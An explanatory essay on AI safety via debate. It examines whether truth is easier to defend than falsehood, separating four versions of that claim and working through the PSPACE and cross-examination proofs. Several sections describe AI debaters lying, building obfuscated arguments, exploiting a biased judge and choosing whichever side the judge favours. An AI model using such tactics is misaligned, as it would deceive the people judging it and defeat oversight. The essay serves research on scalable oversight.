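# The Premise That Truth Is Easier to Defend Than Falsehood in AI Safety via Debate

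## The debate game and its central claim

AI safety via debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue over a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and training rewards the system that the judge declares the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. The proposal assumes that honesty has an advantage over lying when an opponent can respond. When this holds, a judge who could not have worked out the answer alone can still reward the right one. Otherwise, training rewards whichever system is better at misleading the judge.

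### Answers that a supervisor cannot check

People can demonstrate some tasks, such as sorting photographs or picking up a block, and a machine can learn these by imitation. Other tasks are hard to demonstrate but easy to judge. Hardly anyone could control a robot's joints well enough to make it do a backflip, but anyone can tell which of two attempts looks more like one. Developers use similar judgements to train chatbots, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People score or rank a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind of answer that scores well. This works as long as the scores are right. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues pointed out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that if people cannot tell true answers from false ones, this training teaches a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

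An AI's answer can be hard to grade simply because it is long. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which lays out Google DeepMind's safety plans, imagines an AI that writes legal contracts of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that such a contract does what the client wanted, so grading a single answer takes too long. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. Its paper may read well even if the agent computed hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then wrote up the most surprising one. Scalable oversight is the general problem of giving accurate feedback to a system that is more capable than the people overseeing it.

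One remedy is to have a second AI look for flaws. For the contract, it would only have to find a few bad lines, which a person could then read and judge. But the criticism may also be mistaken or dishonest in ways the person cannot see, and so may a criticism of that criticism. Irving and colleagues extended this exchange into a debate, in which two systems argue until the judge has enough to decide.

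### The rules

In its simplest form the game has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be identical.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. Each debater tries to make its own chance of winning as large as possible, and one gains exactly what the other loses.

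The question might be whether to interview a job applicant, with the applicant's résumé attached. The judge needs some instruction about what winning means, and Irving and colleagues suggested an informal one: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The arguing is mainly for training. After training, a user can ask a question and take the answer from the second step without running a debate.

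The fifth step makes this a zero-sum game. If the winner scores plus one and the loser minus one, the scores always add up to zero, so the debaters cannot both gain by cooperating, and each has a reason to expose the other's false statements. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but thought this would be worse. Nobody has a definition of honesty to check the debaters against, so the pair could agree on statements that are consistent but all false.

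The opponent also has to be good enough to expose false claims, since a much stronger debater could tell lies that a weaker one couldn't refute. The proposal addresses this through self-play, in which one AI model plays both sides and so always faces an opponent of its own strength. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, learned the same way.

### One line of argument for a whole tree

The standard illustration is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice, the first debater, answers "Alaska", and Bob answers "Bali". The judge leans towards Bob because Bali sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, which makes Alaska look like the right answer. Bob responds that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, so Bali looks better again unless Alice can find a problem with the expedited service.

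The judge in this example could twice have felt sure while missing part of the argument, first the passport and then the faster service. The debate therefore continues until one debater no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind and resigns, even if the judge feels ready to decide sooner.

When debating the holiday, someone could say that Bali has better beaches, that Alaska is pleasant in summer, or that Hawaii is warm and Americans don't need a passport to go there. All the possible points, replies and replies to replies form a tree. With ten sensible options at every turn, a debate of six statements could run a million different ways. The full reason why one destination is better than another is the whole tree, but the judge reads only one path through it.

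That path can stand for the rest because at each fork a debater picks the reply that it expects to do best. If Alice had a stronger objection to Bali than the passport, she would have used it, so when the passport objection fails, its failure also counts against the weaker objections she passed over. This inference depends on the debaters' skill, because if Alice had overlooked a fatal problem with Bali, the judge would have seen exactly the same transcript.

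This also explains why a debater who changes its answer loses. Suppose Alice's second statement had been "Wait, no, Hawaii!" Bob should then win, even if Hawaii really is the best choice, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska and Alice has in effect conceded that. The rule gives Alice a reason to open with the best answer she has. If the judge can reliably compare any two destinations, two statements are enough to find the best one, since any weaker opening loses to a better reply.

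Go has the same structure. A beginner cannot tell whether AlphaZero's move is good, because that depends on an enormous number of possible continuations. But a second copy of AlphaZero can play against the first until the game ends, and then the beginner only has to count the score.

To measure how far a limited judge can get with the help of debate, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. If the power is two, a question twice as long takes four times the work. Computer scientists use polynomial time as a rough stand-in for what is practical. Reading a whole tree of arguments takes far more work, because each additional turn multiplies it. The main theorem, published in 2018, is that perfectly played debates let a polynomial-time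 judge settle any problem in PSPACE, a class thought to extend far beyond what the judge could decide alone. They offered the result as an analogy for human judges.

### The claim and the hopes built on it

A person is not a fixed program, and nothing in the rules prevents a debater from lying. The usefulness of debate for safety therefore rests on what Irving and colleagues labelled their central claim:

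"In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

*AI Safety via Debate* immediately adds that whether the claim is true in a particular setting is an empirical question. It could hold for questions about passports but not moral philosophy, or for one judge but not a more gullible one.

"AI Safety via Debate" describes further hopes that depend on this claim. The first is that at every equilibrium of the debate game, both debaters would try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible while searching for details the other had missed. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player gains by changing its own alone. If a capable opponent can refute a lie more easily than the liar can maintain it, the liar would win more often by switching to the truth, so a pair of strategies that includes a lie is not an equilibrium.

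A second hope was that ordinary training methods, which adjust a model in many small steps towards higher reward, could get close to such an equilibrium and stay there. A third was that debaters at equilibrium would be about as capable as AI systems trained with no safety measures at all. If they were less capable, developers would have a reason to prefer the less safe method.

"AI Safety via Debate" does not treat these consequences as automatic. It describes a cycle that could undo the second hope, in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to catch lies because there are none left to catch, and then one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while. It also concedes that real systems will only ever play approximately well, and that its case for expecting honest mistakes from such systems, rather than deliberate deception, is "far from a solid argument". One section heading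 says that training a superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous.

The evidence in 2018 was limited. One experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, and the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and one for a false digit. Given six pixels chosen at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, explains the gap with the intuition that an image probably contains more pixels that point convincingly to the truth than to a lie.

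The result supports the claim, but in a setting that favors the honest debater. The liar had to name its false digit in advance, and when it could adapt the lie as the game went on, the honest debater's share of wins fell to 74.4%. The liar could also mislead by choosing which pixels to show, but it could not fake them, whereas a debater using words can invent evidence.

### Choosing a side

In the 2018 game, each debater picks its own answer, unlike a barrister, who argues for a client, or a student in a debating contest, who argues for an assigned side. Both debaters may pick the same answer and compete over who supports it better. Irving and colleagues chose this rule so that the game never rewards anyone specifically for fooling the judge. For example, a debater that believes the answer is Alaska can say so, and its opponent can agree.

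The game also differs from competitive debate, where debaters lose marks for every argument they leave unanswered. Here a debater need only show that one of the opponent's arguments is flawed, because otherwise the debate would have to cover the entire tree of arguments. "AI Safety via Debate" suggests that human judges may struggle with this rule. A judge already won over by a moving argument may go on believing it after the opponent has shown that a second, weaker argument was misleading.

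Experimenters usually assign the sides instead of letting debaters choose, giving one the correct answer and the other a wrong one. Irving and colleagues recommended this for early tests. People tend to be honest, so two human volunteers left to choose might both tell the truth, and the experimenters would learn nothing about lies. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) restored some of the choice with a version they called open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it would have given anyway and its opponent argues for the other.

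A debater that is free to choose its side may not choose the one it believes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, first recorded the opinions of four language models on moral dilemmas and other contested questions. They then described to each model a judge with the opposite opinions and asked which side it would like to defend. The models tended to pick the side the judge was said to favour. These questions had no correct answer and the models had no training in debate, so the finding does not settle what trained debaters would do on a question of fact. It does fit the incentives, though. A debater rewarded only for winning will pick the honest side if that side is more likely to win, so letting debaters choose still relies on the central claim that truth is easier to defend.

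Testing the claim also requires a baseline for debate. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, in which a single expert argues to the judge for one of two answers. The judge can ask questions, but no opponent replies. The experimenters assign the expert the correct answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of ordinary human feedback, in which the judge depends on an adviser who may be lying. Kenton and colleagues warned that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat because the set-up is so harsh.

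### Who relies on the claim now

Interest in debate has continued since the small experiments of 2018. In Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, Shah and colleagues treat debate as the prototype for supervising superhuman systems. They restate the central claim as a key requirement for debate to succeed, and describe whether it holds as a major focus of current work. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, where Irving now works, outline a possible argument that an AI system is safe to use inside an AI company. The argument relies mainly on debate training.

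In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used the game to train a large language model, with a weaker model as judge. Li and colleagues (2026) designed new rules intended to make honesty the best policy on every individual question. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, accept that much of debate's promise lies in rewarding honest arguments, but examine how a debater could still steer a judge by choosing which true things to mention. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. They argue that earlier theorists mostly analysed a game between debaters who already know how the judge decides, whereas debaters in training must learn this from the verdicts.

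## Four different claims made in the same words

Lechner and colleagues have doubts about what debaters will learn in training. Someone who has watched a chatbot talk a stranger into a conspiracy theory has a different doubt, since nobody in that conversation argued the other side. Both doubts sound like answers to a single question, whether truth is easier to defend than falsehood. But people use those words for at least four claims:

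- The persuasion version: a speaker without an opponent convinces a judge more easily of a truth than of a falsehood.
- The refutation version: an equally able opponent can find the flaw in a false case and get the judge to see it.
- The equilibrium version: honest answers win when both debaters play as well as possible.
- The training version: training debaters to win brings them close to honest play.

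These claims are easy to confuse. An AI safety textbook from the French centre CeSIA describes an honest model that can keep its story consistent more easily than a dishonest one. Both models then become more persuasive with practice, and the textbook predicts that the honest one will keep winning. But a lie that is hard to sustain today might become easy to sustain after many practice debates.

### A speaker without an opponent

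The persuasion version is the oldest. Aristotle wrote in *Rhetoric* that true things are "practically always easier to prove and easier to believe in", because the facts do not support both sides equally well. He concluded that when judges decide wrongly, the speakers who had truth on their side are to blame. He also admitted that exact knowledge will not convince some audiences. His advice that speakers practise arguing both sides, so that they could answer unfair arguments, is closer to the refutation version.

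According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* (2002), Aristotle used truth's advantage to play down the danger that people would misuse rhetoric, though he knew that demagogues had used it to overthrow democracies. He was describing a tendency that he didn't think made honest speakers safe.

In a well-known passage of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill denied a narrower claim, that truth always triumphs over persecution. He called it one of the "pleasant falsehoods" that people repeat until they become commonplaces. The Reformation, he wrote, broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. The passage is about force, so it does not deny that truth does better in open argument. Mill thought the advantage of a true opinion was that people keep rediscovering it over the ages, until it reappears at a time when it can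 survive. An honest debater can't count on that, because a debate ends after a fixed number of statements.

A modern argument for the persuasion version is that true claims have more and better evidence behind them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) contrast this with the possibility that a speaker who may invent facts can always choose the most compelling ones. They found no consistent advantage for truth when one chatbot talked to one person. This is the kind of result that counts against the persuasion version, since equally skilled speakers, with no opponent replying, move listeners as far towards falsehoods as towards truths.

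Debate does not need the persuasion version of the premise. The Argument's *Who is arguing for?*, a magazine essay by a former college debater, accepts that a language model can argue cogently for virtually any position, but only "in a vacuum". In a debate, the argument also has to survive the strongest available reply.

### Finding the flaw and showing it to the judge

The refutation version is the central claim of Irving and colleagues. They illustrate it with a game where two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and a judge sees nothing. The debaters can talk and draw rectangles, and each may reveal one pixel. Alice truthfully says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob claims the picture shows a dog, so he can't agree and says it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would leave some green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now needs another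 lie that fits the surrounding picture, and eventually the two disagree about a pixel that Alice can reveal. In informal games, Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie.

To win, Alice had to both notice what was wrong with Bob's story and make the judge see it. Abram Demski draws the same distinction in his online essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, where he writes that whether a debater should challenge a lie depends on how hard the lie is to find and how easily the judge will recognise the objection. If an opponent finds the flaw in 90% of false cases and the judge accepts the correct objection 90% of the time, 81% of lies fail. If either figure falls to 30%, only 27% fail, and it is impossible to tell from the verdicts alone whether the opponent or the judge needs to improve.

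Beth Barnes, who ran debates between people at OpenAI to test possible rules, stressed the opponent's role in an interview with Filan (2021). A transcript in which one side seems to win is evidence for that side's answer only if the other side raised the relevant criticisms. If capable people couldn't find an error that experimenters knew was in an argument, that could count against this half of the refutation version.

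The judge can decide wrongly even when the opponent rebuts a false claim correctly. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. If Bob opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Alice's correct reply may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Irving and colleagues suggested asking judges for their opinion after each statement. If the judge still switches sides in response to the final statements, the debate has not worked.

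When experimenters assign a debater the wrong answer, they count its defence as lying. Carro and colleagues object that a liar must also believe the statement is false. A model that sincerely holds the wrong answer may defend it differently from one that knows better, so these experiments test how well judges reject wrong answers, which is only part of catching lies.

### The best play and the play that training finds

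The refutation version could be true of most lies and still leave a few that work, while the equilibrium version concerns the best lie available. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) state the equilibrium version as the hypothesis that optimal play in the debate game leads to true and useful answers. Their intuition was that this depends on whether the judge's ability exceeds a threshold. They expected debate to make a biased judge more accurate if the judge is willing to adjust, but less accurate if the judge happily accepts anything that confirms a prejudice. The best strategy against the second kind of judge might be quite malicious.

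A dishonest strategy that keeps beating the best replies would count against the equilibrium version. Wins by honest debaters are weaker evidence for it, because a more skilled liar may appear later. In the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, Irving and colleagues therefore didn't train the debaters, but gave them a search program with full access to the judge. In the version where the liar had to name its false digit in advance, they played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if it won any of them. This comes close to testing best play, although on a very small problem.

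The training version adds a claim about how real systems learn. Barnes said that if people don't even slightly favour the truth when two evenly matched debaters argue, the prospects for supervising AI in general look poor. A slight preference would be enough for the equilibrium version, because honesty is the best strategy if it wins 51% of debates against every lie. But a model in training learns from a limited number of verdicts, and an edge of one percentage point over an even split would need about 10,000 debates to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for telling an effect from luck.

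Evidence against the training version would be a model that wins more and more debates while the judge's verdicts become no more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that judge accuracy rose by four percentage points after debate training, while consultancy training brought no such gain. But in their 2026 training experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that convincing the judge of the true solution seemed considerably harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots.

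Safety arguments need both the training version and the equilibrium version of the claim. Holland and colleagues note that Buhl and colleagues' safety case links success in debate to honesty only under additional assumptions about training and deployment.

### How one version can hold while another fails

Evidence about one version may reveal little about the others. Suppose a speaker with no opponent convinces 60% of judges, whether defending a truth or a lie. The persuasion version is then false. Now suppose the lie convinces only 20% when an equally able opponent answers it. The honest debater wins 80% of the debates, so the refutation version holds. An experiment without an opponent would have found the truth and the lie equally persuasive and missed the effect of the opponent's reply.

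The reverse can also happen. Suppose unopposed truths convince 70% of judges and unopposed lies convince 50%, so the persuasion version holds. But in a debate, the liar presents an argument with 10,000 steps and one error, and the opponent has time to check only 100 steps. The opponent will find the error in one debate out of a hundred. Even if the judge always recognises the error when the opponent points it out, the lie still convinces 49.5% of judges. This is an extreme case of an obfuscated argument, which is an argument known to contain an error that neither debater can locate with feasible effort.

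The equilibrium version of the claim could still be true despite that example, because debaters with unlimited computing power would check all 10,000 steps and the liar would lose. A proof about such debaters can therefore be correct even if real opponents keep missing the error.

Refutation can also succeed in most cases without honesty being the best strategy. For example, a dishonest debater might have 100 possible lies. The honest debater wins 80% of the time against 99 of them, but the last one convinces 70% of judges even after the best possible reply. If experimenters pick lies at random, honesty wins 79.5% of debates and the refutation version looks sound. But a perfect player would use the last lie every time, and honesty would then win only 30% of debates.

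Training might not discover that lie. If it is one of a billion possible lies and a model tries a million different ones during training, the chance of finding it is about one in a thousand. The debaters would then probably end up close to honest play, even though a perfect player would lie. Training can also fail to find honest play when honesty is the best strategy. Suppose a skilled refutation wins 80% of debates but a clumsy first attempt wins 30%, while a bluff that appeals to the judge's prejudices wins 45% from the start. A method that improves a model in small steps may strengthen the bluff and never reach the skilled refutation.

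### When the debaters are very able

*Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate* (Tyre, 2022) summarises a conversation with John Wentworth about the best possible debaters. It examines a form of the equilibrium version, the assumption that as debaters approach perfect skill, their best strategy becomes making valid arguments for true conclusions.

Tyre proposed public discussion as a counterexample, since simple falsehoods often beat complicated truths there. His example was the minimum wage. The case for it takes a few sentences, and Tyre thought a convincing reply might take a slim economics textbook (he acknowledged in a footnote that more sophisticated arguments for the policy may exist). A textbook gives a dishonest opponent far more claims to attack. Suppose a true explanation has 20 steps, and a critic has a 2% chance at each step of raising an objection that looks fatal. The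 critic then succeeds 33% of the time, compared with 14% against a false argument with only three steps and a 5% chance at each.

He also compared debate to an efficient market, in which competition pushes prices down to the cost of production. If shoppers expect three times as much pleasure from a lollipop as they will get, the market still works efficiently, but it produces too many lollipops. Competition between debaters would likewise produce the most persuasive arguments, and if the judge is biased, skilled debaters will exploit any difference between what is persuasive and what is true. Tyre argued that the assumption holds robustly only if a judge never finds a false argument more appealing than the correct reply. He doubted this, given what he knew of human psychology.

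A commenter called rvnnt went further, arguing that a more capable debater gets better at convincing people of both truths and falsehoods. For a complex claim, such as that a certain AI program would be unsafe to run, the strongest debaters might find either side about equally easy to argue, so something other than the truth would mostly decide what they argued. As stated, this argument applies only to the persuasion version, because two claims can be equally easy to argue alone but very unequal once someone replies, as in the example where both convinced 60% of judges. Tyre's argument is more serious for debate because it includes the opponent.

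Two other commenters replied to Tyre. PeterMcCluskey agreed that debate looks unpromising by default but saw plenty of room to improve it. PeterMcCluskey attributed perhaps half the trouble with public discussion to social goals that distract people from reality, and suggested that people could reject any proposal too complex to understand and keep asking for simpler ones. Cartografie thought that debate should disfavour long arguments, because each uncertain step makes the conclusion less likely to be true, and responded to the concern about biased judges by saying that every way of forming beliefs depends on its starting assumptions.

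The point about length works when the steps are uncertain. It does not answer Tyre's textbook objection if every step in the book is correct and the short argument is false. The rules of debate provide a better answer by narrowing the dispute to one step. If the judge reliably decides that step correctly, an honest debater can defend a correct textbook of any length, because any step the critic chooses will be sound. Tyre's objection then becomes a worry that judges will accept bad objections to single steps.

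Barnes had already answered the comparison with public discussion in 2021. As far as she could see, people had not tried very hard to design debates that favour the truth, and AI debates can use rules that human debates can't. For example, one can save a copy of an AI debater early in the debate and question it later without showing it what has been said since. This forces the debater to keep its answers consistent. She still considered convincing but wrong arguments a real problem and wasn't confident that such rules would be enough.

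### Does every bad argument have an answer?

Demski tried to state what the world must be like for honest replies to be available. He started from Stuart Armstrong's hypothesis that if an outcome would be terrible by a person's own values, there is some way to explain to that person why. Demski called such an explanation a defeater. A system trained to produce defeaters might produce convincing but false ones, so he added that bad defeaters have defeaters too, however deep the exchange goes. He reasoned that it is hard to see what it would mean for an argument to be bad in a way that nobody could ever explain.

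The assumption is only that the explanation exists. An opponent still has to find it, and in the example with 10,000 steps, hardly anyone does. The assumption also doesn't rule out what Demski called pseudo-defeaters, which are convincing but false replies to good arguments.

To discourage them, he proposed a non-zero-sum game that scores every statement separately. A debater gains one point for a reply that seems to defeat the previous statement, and the debater who made that statement loses two. Conceding loses no points. If the penalty were only one point, a bluff would at worst break even, and it would gain a point whenever the debate stopped before the opponent answered. With a two-point penalty, challenging a lie is worthwhile only if the challenge is more than twice as likely to succeed as a dishonest answer to it. If the challenge succeeds 60% of the time and the opponent then defeats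 it 20% of the time, the challenger gains 0.2 points on average. If the opponent defeats it 40% of the time, the challenger loses 0.2 points on average and does better to leave the lie unchallenged.

In the comments, Rohin Shah, later a lead author of Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, asked what would happen if every argument, honest or not, had a reply that the judge found convincing. Under Demski's scoring, the first debater could lie and the second would concede, expecting the first to answer any honest objection with another convincing lie. Shah argued that in this worst case no scoring rule based on the judge's verdicts could make honesty the only equilibrium, because nothing in the game would distinguish honest statements from dishonest ones.

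Demski agreed. He supposed that a sufficiently intelligent opponent could find a convincing reply to any claim, but that false replies to true claims might be much harder to find than true replies to false ones. Training could then produce honest debaters, even though perfect debaters would have no particular reason to be honest. This keeps the training version of the premise but gives up the claim that perfect play must be honest. It also becomes less reassuring as debaters improve, because they will find more of the false replies.

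## Why the claim holds for debaters with unlimited computing power

Shah's worst case, in which every argument has a reply that the judge finds convincing, can happen only if the judge accepts false replies. Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a computer program that has little time but makes no mistakes. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, the equilibrium version of the claim is a theorem. A liar loses to perfect play because the opponent can always trace a false conclusion back to a false step small enough for the judge to check.

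### From checking an answer to judging an argument

Complexity theorists sort problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. The class P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. For example, checking whether a parcel company's given timetable gets every parcel delivered by six o'clock is in P, because a program can add up the minutes each van takes.

Deciding whether any such timetable exists is harder, because even a small company has more possible timetables than a program could ever try. But if someone supplies one that works, the program can confirm it quickly. NP is the class of problems where every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence, or witness, that a program can check in polynomial time. Someone who thinks that no timetable works has nothing comparable to show.

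PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the length of the question, however long the program runs. Because a program can erase and reuse its memory, it can do a very long computation with a small amount. For example, 200 bits are enough to count to 2^200, which is about 1.6 × 10^60.

Irving and colleagues arranged these classes as a ladder, on which each rung adds a move to the debate. With the parcel company, the rungs look like this:

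| Who moves | Question | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Does this timetable deliver everything by six? | P |
| Alice | Is there a timetable that does? | NP |
| Alice, Bob | Is there a timetable that does, for all choices of ten roads to close? | Second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| Alice, Bob, Alice | Is there a timetable such that, for all closures, there is a set of detours that still gets everything delivered? | Third level of the polynomial hierarchy |
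| Alice and Bob, for a number of turns that grows with the question | The same, with new closures and new detours all day | PSPACE |

When Alice and Bob have one move each, Alice names a timetable, Bob names ten roads to close, and the judge checks whether the timetable still works with those roads closed. On a map with 1,000 roads, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to close ten of them, far too many for the judge to check, but if any of them ruins the timetable, a perfect opponent will name one that does. However many moves the debate has, Alice makes the "there is" moves and Bob makes the "for all" moves. The judge's task stays easy because the judge only ever follows one set of vans through one day.

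Irving and colleagues compared P to tasks that people can demonstrate, and NP to tasks that they can only judge, such as the robot's backflip. Debate is for tasks that a supervisor can't even judge without help.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem says that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that perfect play, in a debate with polynomially many moves, gives the right answer. Irving and colleagues proved it in two sentences, because most of the work was already in the textbooks. Every yes-or-no question in PSPACE is equivalent to a statement of this form:

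∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Here q is the question, H is the judge's program, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for all". The statement means that Alice has a first move such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a next move, and so on, with the judge finally saying yes. If the statement is true, Alice can choose a move on each turn that keeps it true whatever Bob replies. If it is false, Bob can answer any move by Alice with one that keeps it false. So whichever debater is right has a winning strategy.

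*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sketches a proof that a question about memory is equivalent to a game, and the proof is itself a kind of debate. A program with 100 bits of memory, including a record of which instruction comes next, has 2^100 possible states, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A program that returns to an earlier state will loop forever, so one that finishes must do so within that many steps.

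Alice claims that the program answers yes, and writes out the contents of its memory halfway through the run. If the program answers no, then either its memory doesn't match what she wrote at the halfway point, or the program doesn't get from that state to a yes. Bob points to a half that is wrong, Alice writes out the memory at the middle of that half, and they repeat the process. After 100 rounds they are arguing about a single step, which the judge can run.

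Debates of this kind cannot solve problems outside PSPACE, because a program could work out who would win using only polynomial memory. It could explore the tree of possible debates one branch at a time, reusing the same memory for each branch, though this might take an extremely long time.

The mathematics is much older than the safety proposal. In *Alternation*, Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer (1981) described a computer that splits into several copies at each branching point. At a "there is" branch, it accepts if at least one copy accepts, and at a "for all" branch, it accepts only if every copy does. They proved that such a machine can solve in polynomial time exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve with polynomial memory. In *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, Feigenbaum (1998) restated this result as an argument between two players with unlimited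 computing power before a polynomial-time referee. Irving and colleagues' new idea was to train AI systems by having them play this game.

Feigenbaum's survey also shows that PSPACE can be reached without a clever opponent. Complexity theorists proved around 1990 that one unlimited player is enough if the other side chooses its questions by tossing coins and the referee accepts a small chance of error. Debate is still a more natural model for human supervision, because it needs only the judge's decision on the final step. The one-player proofs translate the whole question into algebra, which requires an explicit formula for how the referee reaches a verdict, and nobody can write such a formula for a person's judgement.

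### Counting the primes up to 16

Irving and colleagues illustrated the theorem with a debate about the number of primes below some limit. In a small version, the limit is 16 and the correct answer is six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Alice says seven. She must split the range in half and give a count for each half, and the two counts must add up to her total. Bob then challenges one half, and they repeat the process on that half until the range contains a single number.

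| Range in dispute | True count | Alice's count | How Alice splits it | What Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 6 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 2 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 0 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge now only needs to check whether 15 is prime. It equals 3 × 5, so Alice loses. The judge has checked four additions and one number, without counting the primes in any range.

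Alice could instead have put the extra prime in the lower half, claiming five primes up to 8 and two above it. Bob would then have challenged the lower half, and the debate might have ended with her insisting that 4 is prime. Wherever she puts the extra prime, her total is too high by one. Because the judge checks the addition, the errors in the two halves must also add up to one, so at least one half contains an error. The same reasoning applies when she splits that half, and so on down to a single number.

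Now suppose Alice says six. She can give the true count for both halves, four and two, and keep telling the truth at every later split. Whatever Bob challenges, he will end up at a true statement about one number. Truth therefore has the advantage in the theorem, however well either debater argues, because a false total must have a false part for the opponent to attack and a true total need not.

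Bob can only be sure of winning if he knows which half is false. If he had opened by challenging Alice's correct claim that there are four primes up to 8, she could have told the truth from then on and won the debate with a false total. So the debaters still have to count the primes, even though the judge doesn't.

For a range of numbers with up to 200 binary digits, the debate takes 200 splits, and the judge only has to check some additions and one number. The best algorithm for counting primes that Irving and colleagues knew of in 2018 would need roughly 2^100 steps for the same range, which would take about 40,000 years on a computer that performs 10^18 steps a second.

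The same splitting method works for many other totals, including averages, but it makes some simple questions slow to resolve. The debaters need about 20 rounds to settle the average of a million records, and they must describe each group of records in a way the judge can follow.

### Evidence too long to write down

In the proof of the theorem, Alice writes out the program's entire memory at each midpoint. If the memory is too large for that, she can give only a vague description, which she can later interpret to suit whichever half Bob challenges. Cross-examination, the questioning of saved copies that Barnes described, prevents this. Buhl and colleagues note that with cross-examination, perfectly played debates before a polynomial-time judge can answer any question in NEXP. This class resembles NP, except that the witness may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

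Suppose a map has 2^200 regions, and a short rule determines which of them share a border. Alice claims that the map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match. A list of each region's colour would prove this, but nobody could write out a list that long.

Bob uses two copies of Alice saved at the start of the debate. He asks one for the colour of a region and the other for the colour of a neighbouring region. The copies can't communicate, and each hears only its own question, so neither can tell which border Bob is checking and adjust its answer. Identical copies also give identical answers to the same question. Their possible answers therefore form one fixed colouring of the entire map, as if Alice had written it out beforehand.

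If no valid colouring exists, this colouring must give two neighbouring regions the same colour. With unlimited computing power, Bob can find them, ask the copies for their colours, and show the judge the answers. The judge only has to confirm that the regions share a border and that the colours match. If the copies gave random answers instead, Bob could ask about one region several times and show the judge the contradictory answers.

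Complexity theorists had already found that hiding information from the players can make such games more powerful. Li and colleagues credit Feige and Kilian with a 1997 model in which two opponents communicate privately with the judge. In *Alternation*, by contrast, every copy of the machine works in the open. According to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, Feige and Kilian showed that private games with polynomially many turns can decide every problem in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. EXP contains PSPACE and is contained in NEXP. If each player speaks only once, at the same time as the other, private games can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

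### How little the judge has to read

A polynomial-time judge might still have to read a very long transcript. To measure how much reading is necessary, Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined a problem's Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the question and the transcript together, that a judge must read to be sure of deciding correctly.

The upper limit comes from treating a calculation as a circuit, a network of gates that each turn two bits into one. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Alice writes down the output of every gate in the circuit. Bob either accepts her work or names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's name, its two inputs and the output Alice gave for it, and checks only that gate.

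If the circuit has s gates, it takes log₂(s) bits to name one of them. The gate's output and inputs add three more, so the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. That is about 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates and 43 for one with a trillion.

The honest debater wins here for the same reason as in the prime-counting debate. A false final output requires a mistake at some gate, because the output would be correct if every gate followed correctly from its inputs. If Alice has made no mistake, there is no faulty gate for Bob to name.

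Brown-Cohen and colleagues then applied this to the judge. The debaters first hold an ordinary debate. Alice, rather than the judge, then writes out the calculation that leads to the verdict, and Bob can point to an error in it. Since the original judge needed only polynomial time, its calculation fits in a circuit of polynomial size, and the new judge needs to read only a logarithmic number of bits.

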